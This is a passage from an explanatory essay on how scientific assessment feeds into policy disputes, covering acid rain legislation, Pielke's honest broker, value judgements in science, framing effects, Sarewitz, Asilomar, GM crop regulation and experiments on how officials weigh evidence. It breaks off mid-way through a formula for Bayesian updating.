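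That law required power stations to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below the 1980 level, and let them trade emission permits. NAPAP does not seem to have supplied the 10 million figure. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) say in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that no credible estimates existed of the benefits of different targets. Officials chose the figure because they thought further cuts would become much more expensive near that point, and because it was large enough to win over environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. A NAPAP official remembered hearing that the figure, in millions of tons, needed two digits to please the Canadians.

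NAPAP's final assessment might not have changed this even if it had come out earlier. It compared cuts of 8, 10 and 12 million tons and found only marginal differences in their benefits, so legislators could have cited it for any of the three. A 1981 National Academy of Sciences report had already envisaged cutting emissions by about half, and the new law did roughly that.

People close to the programme disagree about whether it had any influence. In *NAPAP*, Russell, who chaired the programme's oversight board, judged its effect on the law "virtually nil". Mahoney said the date of the final report made no difference because he had taken part in White House discussions while officials were shaping the bill and was "very well heard". However, he had argued for 12 million tons and did not get them. Janetos answers "yes and no". He thinks surveys of lakes and streams told officials how far the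 damage had spread, but the details of most of the expensive atmospheric research never entered the discussions about trading permits. Probably the accumulated evidence made the problem harder to deny, which is what Weiss calls conceptual use, and politics determined the date and the size of the cut. In 1989 the leadership of the Senate had passed from Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, to George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the pollution.

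People who share the facts can still disagree about what to do, as the two directors did. Both knew the programme's research as well as anyone. Kulp said after he left that the law was expensive and that the small economic damage from acid rain did not justify it, while Mahoney wanted it to go further. More measurements of lakes would not have settled their disagreement, because it was about how much a damaged lake matters.

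Later research did, however, change the case for the law. Some studies in 1990 had expected its costs and benefits to be about equal. Schmalensee and Stavins put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of those benefits come from people breathing fewer fine sulphate particles, while lakes and forests have recovered slowly. If Congress had known in 1981 how harmful the particles were, arguing for delay would have been much harder. But NAPAP's health research dealt mainly with metals that acidified water might leach from water systems, so another ten years of the same programme might not have revealed that harm either.

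### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke, a political scientist, later offered a rule for telling when science can settle a dispute. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes a group of people in a building as a tornado approaches. They all want to live, so once they know where it is heading, they will quickly agree on whether to go to the basement. If the same people were debating whether to allow abortion, they could learn any amount of embryology and still disagree, because their values differ. Pielke thinks the linear model works in "tornado politics," where people share values and uncertainty is low, but not in "abortion politics."

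Pielke thinks people often treat the second kind of dispute as if it were the first. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* summarises his view of the result as a political conflict in scientific language. In *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), Pielke describes how supporters of the Kyoto Protocol rejected a climate paper's conclusions, while opponents of the treaty accepted them.

Pielke also distinguishes four roles for experts, which he illustrates with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A *pure scientist* offers only some general facts about nutrition. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open, but recommends none. An *issue advocate* steers the visitor to one restaurant. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* lays out all the places to eat so that the visitor can choose according to taste and budget. Pielke thinks the first two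 roles suit tornado politics and the other two suit abortion politics. He accepts that a democracy needs all four, including advocates, and objects mainly to "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he wants institutions to do the honest brokering, since few individuals can set out every option fairly. The OTA, which compared programmes without recommending one, came close to this.

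The usual complaint about the honest broker is that somebody still has to decide which options to present. No broker can present every conceivable policy, and leaving one out may matter more than recommending another. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society of science scholars, favors an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that all analysis serves somebody's interests and that analysts should admit whose while still trying to help solve the common problem. This approach is more candid, but it relies on every interest having an analyst, and coal companies can afford more analysts than anglers can. A reviewer in *American Scientist* suggests that the view of democracy behind the honest broker, in which experts clarify the choices for everyone else, is closer to "guided democracy".

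Other critics think two types of politics are too few. The 2012 climate blog post *earthquake politics tornado politics* presents a typology that adds earthquakes and climate change, where some of the uncertainty is irreducible. Everyone in an earthquake zone may want the same thing and still get no usable forecast. Ozone also fits Pielke's scheme poorly. In 1986 the parties had conflicting interests and the science was uncertain, yet they had a treaty within a year, and two years later the issue looked much more like tornado politics. The distinction is still useful because it shows that agreement on facts brings agreement on policy only when people want roughly the same thing, but it offers no way to reach a decision when they don't.

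### Can assessors stay neutral?

Even in tornado politics, somebody has to decide when the evidence for a tornado is good enough to sound the siren. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must judge whether it is strong enough before accepting one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements to do science. One can use the harm from each kind of mistake to calculate a threshold for action, but Rudner's argument requires only that the harm matters.

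Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who will give it to children needs more assurance than a vet who will give it to animals, so one verdict cannot suit both. Jeffrey thought the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each of them decide. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that being 95% confident of something is a state of belief, not a matter of accepting a further hypothesis.

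Jeffrey seems right about that, and his advice works well when the probability comes from a routine test with a known error rate. But most assessors must base their probabilities on earlier decisions. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to those decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is a set of rat liver slides from an experiment on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides over the years reported different numbers of cancers, because some growths were borderline. Calling those growths malignant risks needless regulation, while calling them benign risks missing a danger to public health. Any probability a statistician calculates from the counts therefore depends on which mistake the pathologist chose to risk.

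Douglas later distinguished two roles for values in science. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not serve as evidence. A pathologist may call a doubtful growth malignant because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but may not ignore a clearly healthy liver because she dislikes the chemical industry. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but an outsider who sees only the final count can't tell which of the two the pathologist did.

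Gregor Betz defended neutrality in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), partly on the democratic ground that scientists are not elected. When a choice would depend on values, he argues, scientists can hedge by making a weaker claim that is beyond reasonable doubt, such as a range or a statement of what follows from a given assumption. Several of the disputes described above would have gone better this way. An assessor of the nitrosamine could have given officials the results from all three curves instead of picking one. NAPAP's chapter on lakes did report results for pH 5, 5.5 and 6, and the dispute began when the summary used only one of them.

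Hedging becomes harder as the choices multiply. Two options for each of the Red Book committee's 25 choices in hazard identification would give more than 33 million combinations, too many for any official to read. Assessors can give the full range of results instead, but it may be too wide to be useful, and narrowing it means deciding which possibilities to ignore. NAPAP had a similar problem when it rated its confidence in each finding from zero to four stars. One of its officials recalled that a statement had to be "completely stupid" to earn the top rating. The final report gave four stars to the finding that it was highly uncertain which states would buy or sell permits.

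Betz can answer that many useful claims are beyond reasonable doubt, and that nobody weighs the consequences of error before relying on the boiling point of water. But policy disputes mostly arise near the frontiers of research, as a Cornell professor observes in *Returning from the Brink* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017). Katie Steele raised a further difficulty in *The Scientist Qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). Advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a standard scale, such as the IPCC's, and when a belief falls between two terms, they must choose which way to err.

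Assessors can hand over many value judgements to officials, but not all. The uniform guidelines that the Red Book committee wanted deal with some of the rest. Estimates that follow the guidelines still lean one way, but an accountable body chose the direction in public and anyone can look it up. This works for regulators who assess one carcinogen after another, but assessors of a new technology usually start before anyone has written the guidelines.

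## How can a dispute over framing weaken an assessment?

Someone who thinks an assessment addressed the wrong question can reject its conclusions without disputing any of its measurements. Uniform guidelines can specify which dose-response curve to use, but they don't help when the parties disagree about which question the assessment should address.

Framing starts with defining the problem, and public health officials and parents can define the problem of vaccination differently. Officials usually ask how many people will fall ill under each policy. In *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Daniel Hicks imagines a mandatory programme that prevents 5,000 cases of measles and causes 50 serious side effects. The programme is clearly worthwhile by the officials' definition. But a hesitant parent wants to know whether their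 child will be among the 50, and can't tell that from a total for the whole population.

Experts who agree on the question may also have good reasons to rely on different evidence. Hicks found that supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops tend to cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have weak methods. Opponents tend to cite controlled experiments, which are more rigorous but may be a poor guide to what an ordinary farmer will harvest.

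The way assessors express a result can also change how dangerous something looks. For example, the psychologist Paul Slovic writes in *The Risk Game* that American coal mines became much less risky per ton of coal between 1950 and 1970, but slightly riskier per employee. He gives no figures, but one can calculate the rates from the deaths and employment in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the federal mine safety regulator (MSHA), and the output in *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, from the government's energy statistics agency (EIA).

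| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Coal (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Between 1950 and 1970, coal-mining deaths per ton fell while deaths per miner rose. Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner, and the average miner's output grew to about 3.7 times its 1950 level, which more than offset the fall in deaths per ton. Slovic thinks the rate per ton makes more sense for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, and the rate per miner for a union leader.

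Better analysis can settle part of this dispute. Deaths vary a lot from year to year, and comparing 1951 with 1969 shows the risk falling from 1.78 to 1.52 deaths per thousand miners. Averaging the first five years and the last five removes most of the freedom to choose which years to compare, and the risk still rises by 22%. But averaging can't show whether to divide deaths by miners or by tons.

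Wording can change people's choices even when the numbers are equivalent. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68% of surgical patients were alive after a year, and others that 32% had died. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given deaths, and the effect was as strong among doctors. An assessor can easily present both versions, but presenting every reasonable definition of the problem is harder because each may need its own research.

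### Sarewitz's argument

Sarewitz (2004) argues that more research often makes a political dispute worse, even when all the scientists are competent and honest. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* begins with the dispute over the 2000 US presidential election, which politicians and judges settled without scientists.

George W. Bush's certified lead over Al Gore in Florida was 537 votes out of almost six million. Officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because each seemed to show either no vote or votes for more than one candidate. Sarewitz imagines the two campaigns asking a team of neutral experts to find the true count. Few political questions look better suited to science, since the answer is a whole number and finding it takes only addition.

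The team would soon need statisticians to estimate the error rates of voting machines, materials scientists to study how paper tabs on punch cards respond to pressure, and psychologists to test whether confusing ballots had misled voters. Other experts would dispute their methods. To combine the results, the team would need a rule for what counts as a valid vote, and each party would prefer the rule that helped its candidate. In an unofficial newspaper recount, either man could have won, depending on the rule. In reality, the Supreme Court ended the recounts, and the country had a president-elect 36 days after the vote without agreement on the true tally.

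The comparison slightly overstates what politics can settle. A court can largely resolve a disputed election by naming a winner, because elections exist to choose one, but ruling that a solvent is harmless does not make it harmless.

Sarewitz argues more generally that environmental disputes suffer from an "excess of objectivity". Nature is so complicated that honest research yields far more facts than anyone can use, and people with different values can each assemble a sound set of facts that supports them. He gives the example of the argument that emissions cause warming, that warming makes extreme weather worse, and that cutting emissions will therefore reduce the damage. When he wrote, weather records did not yet clearly show that extreme weather was getting worse, and disaster researchers attributed rising losses mainly to growing population and wealth in exposed places. Someone could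 accept that the planet was warming and still think that building codes mattered more than emissions. Sarewitz thinks every use of the relevant facts is selective because nobody knows how to add them all up, so he does not regard this as ordinary cherry-picking.

He also thinks that scientists' disciplines incline them towards certain values. Oceanographers in California planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves as they crossed the ocean, but biologists feared the noise would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm nor rule out this harm. The oceanographers read the study as permission to go ahead, while the biologists read it as support for their objections.

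In 2001 two ecologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, reported that genes from GM maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said the paper was "not worth the paper it's written on" because the genetic tests were only preliminary. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plant populations, also found faults in the paper's second half but thought the first half was well supported.

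On this view, uncertainty is often a lack of agreement between bodies of knowledge rather than a lack of knowledge. It tends to grow when the stakes rise, because more institutions and disciplines examine the question. In 1985 government seismologists gave a 95% probability that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, in a thinly populated part of California, by 1993, but it didn't come until 2004. Sarewitz doubts that they would have expressed such confidence about San Francisco.

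His other main example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade its researchers estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock. Critics pushed the department into digging a tunnel, where scientists found traces of fallout from atomic bomb tests. Water had therefore travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years, and outside experts raised the estimate to between 1 and 30 millimetres a year.

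Yucca Mountain also has a more conventional explanation, which is that the first estimate was wrong and a measurement exposed the error. The range widened, but officials knew more than before. Uncertainty can also shrink during a bitter dispute. Sarewitz mentioned an unexplained gap between surface and satellite records of warming, which climate sceptics often cited. A 2006 US government report found that the gap had largely disappeared once scientists corrected errors in the satellite and balloon data. Sarewitz had predicted that closing the gap "would not really solve anything", and he was right about that, since Congress did not go on to cap emissions.

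He concludes that people must state their values openly and settle their conflicts politically before science can help much. When a controversy is deadlocked, he suggests a "quiet period" for scientific debate, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public deliberations would also have to declare their values and private interests. Politicians could no longer say that they were waiting for more research. Once they had chosen a goal, scientists would help them pursue it and check whether the policy was working.

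But people can't fully settle their values before they know what is at stake. Hardly anyone had a view on the ethics of spray cans before Molina and Rowland warned that the propellants could damage the ozone layer. Sarewitz grants that science often reveals the problem first, but later research may also change what people see as the main harm, as it did when fine particles were identified as the main danger in coal smoke.

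Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on ‘‘How science makes environmental controversies worse’’*, object that the quiet period, in which science is set aside while values are debated, brings back the linear model's division between facts and values. If an ecologist's training carries values with it, as Sarewitz argues, then nobody can separate the two in this way. Lövbrand and Öberg want scientists to talk openly with the people who use their results about how provisional scientific advice is and how society shapes it.

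Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, agree that facts and values do not separate cleanly, but doubt that discussing this would change anything. Most scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to study the sociology of science. They say action on a divisive issue comes when one side gains enough power to impose its agenda, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict. This seems right as a description of politics and fits the ozone and acid rain cases reasonably well. It also weakens Sarewitz's own proposal, because if power and new options decide the matter, an open debate about values might not decide it either.

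### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the experiments should resume.

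The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. This gave the participants a question they could answer in a few days. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to a level of containment, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued similar guidelines. The feared accidents did not happen, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

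Asilomar worked well as a safety assessment, but it did not address who should decide whether the experiments took place in a particular town. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments there and appointed a review board of residents, most of them without scientific training. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the federal guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the city enacted these recommendations in 1977. The residents largely accepted the biologists' technical conclusions once they had a say in the decision.

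The 1976 guidelines simply prohibited researchers from releasing modified organisms into the environment on purpose. Companies soon wanted to do exactly that, with crops.

### Genetically modified crops

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, compares how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. The three countries had access to the same science but defined the problem differently.

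American regulators assessed products. A 1986 federal policy assigned GM organisms to existing agencies under existing laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said that a food's safety depends on its characteristics, not on how breeders developed the plant. The natural test was to compare a GM maize plant with an ordinary one.

British regulators focused on the process of genetic modification, which they thought might have unforeseen effects. From 2000, farmers grew GM crops in one half of each trial field and conventional crops in the other, while ecologists counted weeds and insects. Wildlife did worse among GM beet and oilseed rape and better among GM maize, mainly because of the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop. American regulators, who compared the plants themselves, would have had little reason to run these trials. In March 2004 the British government approved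 the maize with conditions, and within weeks the manufacturer, Bayer, abandoned it as uneconomic.

Germans argued about biotechnology as a *programme* in which the state, scientists and industry would together reshape living things, which reminded many of the Nazi past. In 1989 a court stopped the chemical company Hoechst from operating a plant to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria. It held that parliament had never passed a law authorising the technology, and did not find the plant dangerous. Parliament passed such a law the following year.

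European Union law later gave more weight to safety than many EU citizens did. Sarewitz cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they would not buy GM food even if it were safe, better for the environment and cheaper. They worried about the motives of multinational companies, secrecy in decision-making and the future of European farming. But a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to present evidence of harm to health or the environment. Several governments, including Germany's, banned one insect-resistant maize on these grounds, and the bans stayed in place even though the EU's food safety authority repeatedly found that the evidence did not justify them.

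In 2015 the EU changed the law so that countries could keep out GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. They could also, without giving a reason, ask the manufacturer to exclude their territory. More than half of the member states opted out within the year. The safety assessments seem to have addressed arguments that governments made mainly because the law accepted no others. Hicks reaches a similar conclusion about the wider dispute. Many supporters see food as a commodity and many critics value it for cultural and ecological reasons, and better safety tests would not change either view.

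### Adapting to climate change

Governments can respond to climate change by cutting emissions or by adapting to the effects, for instance with sea walls or drought-resistant crops. Adaptation had only a marginal place in the IPCC's work until its third assessment, in 2001. The political scientist Silke Beck attributes this to the linear model, in which scientists must first show that humans are changing the climate, then predict the effects, and only then consider responses. Adaptation then has to wait for local predictions, which climate models could not supply. But a town that already floods can build a wall without knowing how much emissions contributed to the flooding.

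The way scientists divided the work probably made this worse. Sarewitz notes that climate modellers used "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, while disaster researchers used it to mean protecting people from the effects. He takes this as a sign that the two groups learned little from each other. Beck argues that this framing of adaptation also turned political arguments about how to protect people into arguments about climate science, which gave each side an incentive to attack the evidence. According to Anthropology News, even the models that later assessments used to compare climate policies left out many steps that people might take as temperatures rise.

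Categories can also make a speculative option look routine. In *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, Beck and Mahony trace how the panel classified capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The third assessment counted this as geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The fourth moved it to ordinary mitigation, and the fifth did the same with a newer variant, in which power stations burn crops and bury the carbon. Modelled scenarios in which warming stayed below 2°C came to rely on using this variant late in the century, although nobody had built it on anything like the necessary scale. Beck and Mahony say the IPCC did not examine in any depth the political questions this raised, such as who would lose land to the crops. If the technology fails, people who had no part in the choice will bear the consequences.

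### Frames, interests and plain mistakes

These cases are persuasive partly because whoever recounts them already knows the outcome. Inferring an American "product" frame from the way American law treats products, and then using the frame to explain the law, would be circular. Jasanoff helps avoid this by linking each country's approach to older features of its politics, but the three countries differ in so many ways that other explanations also fit.

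Interests can explain these cases without a theory of framing. American companies led the development of GM crops, and American farmers exported the harvest. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in 2004 that Europe's chemical companies had less to gain, since insect-resistant crops threatened their pesticide sales. At Asilomar, researchers who wanted to get back to work chose a question they could answer themselves. Many environmentalists opposed discussing adaptation to climate change because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992.

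But interests are a weaker explanation for why Hoechst, one of Germany's largest companies, could not start its insulin plant for years. They also do not explain a dispute that Hicks saw as a board member of a food cooperative in Indiana. The biologists there shared the other members' environmentalism and dislike of industrial farming, and had no obvious stake in GM crops, but they disagreed with those members about the technology.

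Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith (1993) came closer to testing the two explanations against each other when they surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also saw more danger than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. This suggests that both training and employment matter. The survey can't show that training causes the difference, since people who worry about nature may be more likely to study biology. Sarewitz himself leaves open which causes which.

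A more serious worry is that talk of frames can protect false claims. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) accept that political decisions often have to come before scientists agree. But they argue that their own field had blurred the line between experts and the public so much that it had no grounds left for limiting who takes part in technical decisions, which they call the "Problem of Extension". They would still consult people without scientific credentials if those people have relevant knowledge, as farmers do about their own land.

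Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and stressed the role of poverty, and his government delayed giving patients antiretroviral drugs. Poverty did make the epidemic worse, and it was reasonable to want a response that dealt with it, but the claim that the drugs did more harm than good was false. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

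Jasanoff argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), a reply to Collins and Evans, that citizens take part in such decisions because they are entitled to hold experts to account, whether or not they have expertise themselves. She also argued that deciding which questions count as technical is partly political.

Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different stages. Anyone may object to how a problem is defined, but a factual claim made within any frame can still be wrong. The vaccine dispute includes both kinds of disagreement. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, even among children whose siblings had autism. Many worried parents had asked about such vulnerable children, so in this case researchers could answer the parents' question. A separate question is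 how far a parent should accept a small risk to one child for the sake of other children.

### Deliberative and plural assessment

One remedy is to involve the affected people before the assessors begin. The Red Book made risk characterisation the last step, in which assessors sum up what they have found. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), another National Research Council committee argued that risk characterisation should start with the decision people face. Officials, scientists and affected groups would first agree on what to study, then alternate between analysis and discussion, so that early results could change the questions. The committee thought the effort should depend on the stakes, and did not want this process for every routine decision. Slovic recommends much the same approach, but warns that it is "no short-term panacea".

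In 1999, George Busenberg described an encouraging example from oil shipping in Alaska. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and spilled oil into Prince William Sound, oil companies and a council representing local residents hired separate experts, who disagreed about how to make tankers safer. The two sides, the state government and the Coast Guard then jointly commissioned a risk assessment and supervised the researchers. The two sides accepted the results, and in 1997 the companies stationed a powerful rescue tug near the entrance to the sound. However, everyone involved wanted fewer spills, and the assessment did not reopen the question of whether to ship oil through the sound at all.

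In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford scored 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions. They found that most produced reasonably good results, especially where a small group negotiated intensively. But some of those groups reached agreement partly by leaving out some people or avoiding the hardest issues. Researchers may also be more likely to write up successes.

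Britain's public consultation on GM crops was less successful. In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate, which included hundreds of local meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires, most of them hostile to the technology. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues (2005) also surveyed a representative sample of the public and found much more ambivalence. Open meetings attract people who already care, so officials could dismiss the debate's result as unrepresentative. The result also didn't bind the government, which approved a GM maize the following year.

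The other remedy is to change the form of the advice. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, asks experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, meaning several defensible answers, each with its assumptions. For coal, this would mean telling a minister that mines had become safer per ton and more dangerous per miner, and explaining when each figure matters. Pielke's honest broker sets out the policy options, and Stirling also wants experts to show how the ranking of those options depends on how people judge them.

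Stirling and Sue Mayer had tried this on GM crops in the late 1990s. They asked a dozen people with different positions in the British debate to compare several ways of growing oilseed rape, including organic, conventional and GM farming. Each participant chose the criteria, weighted them, and scored every option under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Stirling and Mayer then mapped the rankings and the reasons for each, so a reader could see whether two people disagreed about how a crop would perform or about what mattered. The rankings did not settle which crop a minister should allow, and Stirling would not want them to. Beck et al. (2014) cite Stirling and want to apply the same thinking to the design of expert bodies such as the IPCC. They want people to debate how these bodies choose experts and judge evidence instead of copying a standard model.

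Plural advice lets an official who receives four defensible answers pick the most convenient one. It may also lack the authority of a single agreed answer. CIPS's *Whose Views?*, an essay from a Canadian centre for international policy, suggests that a more inclusive IPCC would probably offer governments more useful ideas but could no longer present its reports as a consensus.

Experts may not agree on how to describe their disagreement. In 2001 the British government set up a committee on the risks from radioactive material inside the body and deliberately included scientists and campaigners with opposing views. Its task was to explain where they agreed, where they disagreed and why. By 2004 most members had settled on a text, but two thought it misrepresented their position. The committee took legal advice and left out their dissenting statement, and the two members published their own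 minority report.

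## What do studies of officials show about how they use evidence?

The history of a controversy can show what officials did with the evidence they had, but not what they would have done with different evidence. Experiments can help answer the second question because researchers randomly assign findings to officials. Most experiments on officials concern small programmes such as reminder letters, not the dangers of a new technology, but they still test the linear model's assumption that people who learn the facts will accept them.

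### Findings that changed policy

The best evidence that research can influence officials comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 recently elected mayors who attended a training convention in Brasília in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on how much reminder letters to taxpayers had raised payments in earlier trials. The other 937 mayors got no invitation.

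Interviewers phoned municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each municipality was in. They found that 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session made a municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to send them.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener than the rest. The researchers therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the whole difference, only about four points, to those who attended. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points.

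Reminder letters were also an easy test, because they are cheap and uncontroversial and the mayors already wanted more revenue. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well.

In a second experiment, on beliefs, 764 municipal officials, mainly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards it, although a quarter of the officials did not change theirs at all. They were no more willing to accept a result that confirmed their view than one that contradicted it.

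The officials also gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. One study had about eleven times as many participants as another, so it should have received about eleven times as much weight relative to what an official already believed, but the officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

### Findings that conflict with beliefs

Unlike reminder letters, the question of whether private firms should run public services divides left from right in Denmark. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) used this dispute to test 954 city councillors, 39% of the country's total.

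Some of the councillors saw invented figures for two schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second has the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%. Other councillors got a similar problem about road maintenance. When the suppliers were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the right one, and their politics made no significant difference.

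The results changed when the labels were "public" and "private". Among councillors with the strongest views, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures supported their side, compared with 38% to 61% when the figures supported the other side. These percentages are estimates from a fitted curve, and one of the four comparisons behind them was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

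In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues showed councillors figures comparing a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, for one, three or five types of injury. The same provider did better for every type, by about the same margin. When that was the private provider, the gap in accuracy between the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of private provision grew from 28 points with one line of figures to 50 points with five, although the team had expected more evidence to win over the sceptics.

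This is weaker evidence that facts backfire than it may seem. About two-thirds of the growth in the gap came from the supporters, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. The opponents' accuracy fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the public provider did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that growth was not statistically significant either. The extra lines also repeated one message from one source within a few minutes. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually, because a politician who denies it for years loses credibility.

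Civil servants, whose job is to be impartial, can also misread evidence on policy questions. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development with a similar table of four numbers. The table was read correctly by 65% of staff when it was about whether a skin cream cured rashes, but by only 45%, worse than guessing, when the same numbers were about whether a higher minimum wage raised the incomes of the poor.

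Ideology probably explains only part of this drop. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 points less likely than colleagues with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed the minimum wage hurting the poor. Staff who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so when it showed the opposite. Both effects are much smaller than the 20-point drop, so neutral staff must have done worse on the minimum wage too. That question may have been harder for everyone because it was about districts where incomes rose or fell, not patients who got better or worse.

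The same staff also advised on a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would save 4,000 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 22% chose the gamble. Other staff read that the first treatment would leave 8,000 people dead, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Of this group, 65% chose the gamble. The two versions were not perfectly equivalent, because the first never stated that those not saved would die. But the gap is large and resembles the one the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found among students in 1981.

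At a retreat, 81 of the British department's economists answered similar questions alone and then, apart from three who left early, in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12% in pairs, although practice may account for some of that. Working in pairs did not reduce the effect of describing the disease in terms of deaths. This makes sense, since a colleague can point out a mistake in arithmetic, but whether to think about the 4,000 or the 8,000 is not a question of arithmetic.

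### How officials treat uncertainty

Assessors work hard to tell officials how sure they are, for instance by using the IPCC's scales. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examined, among other questions, whether officials take any notice. Most of the study's 400 participants came through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials who ran or advised on programmes, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

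Each participant estimated how far a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They did this by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw new results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville measured the change with a simple formula:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k \times (\text{study result} - \text{old estimate})$$

Here $k$ is the share of the distance that the participant moved towards the study. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, it should be

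$$k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}^2}{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_{\text{study}}^2}$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{study}}$ are the standard deviations of the old belief and of the study's result. If the two are equally uncertain, $k$ is 0.5. If the study is twice as uncertain as the old belief, $k$ falls to 0.2.

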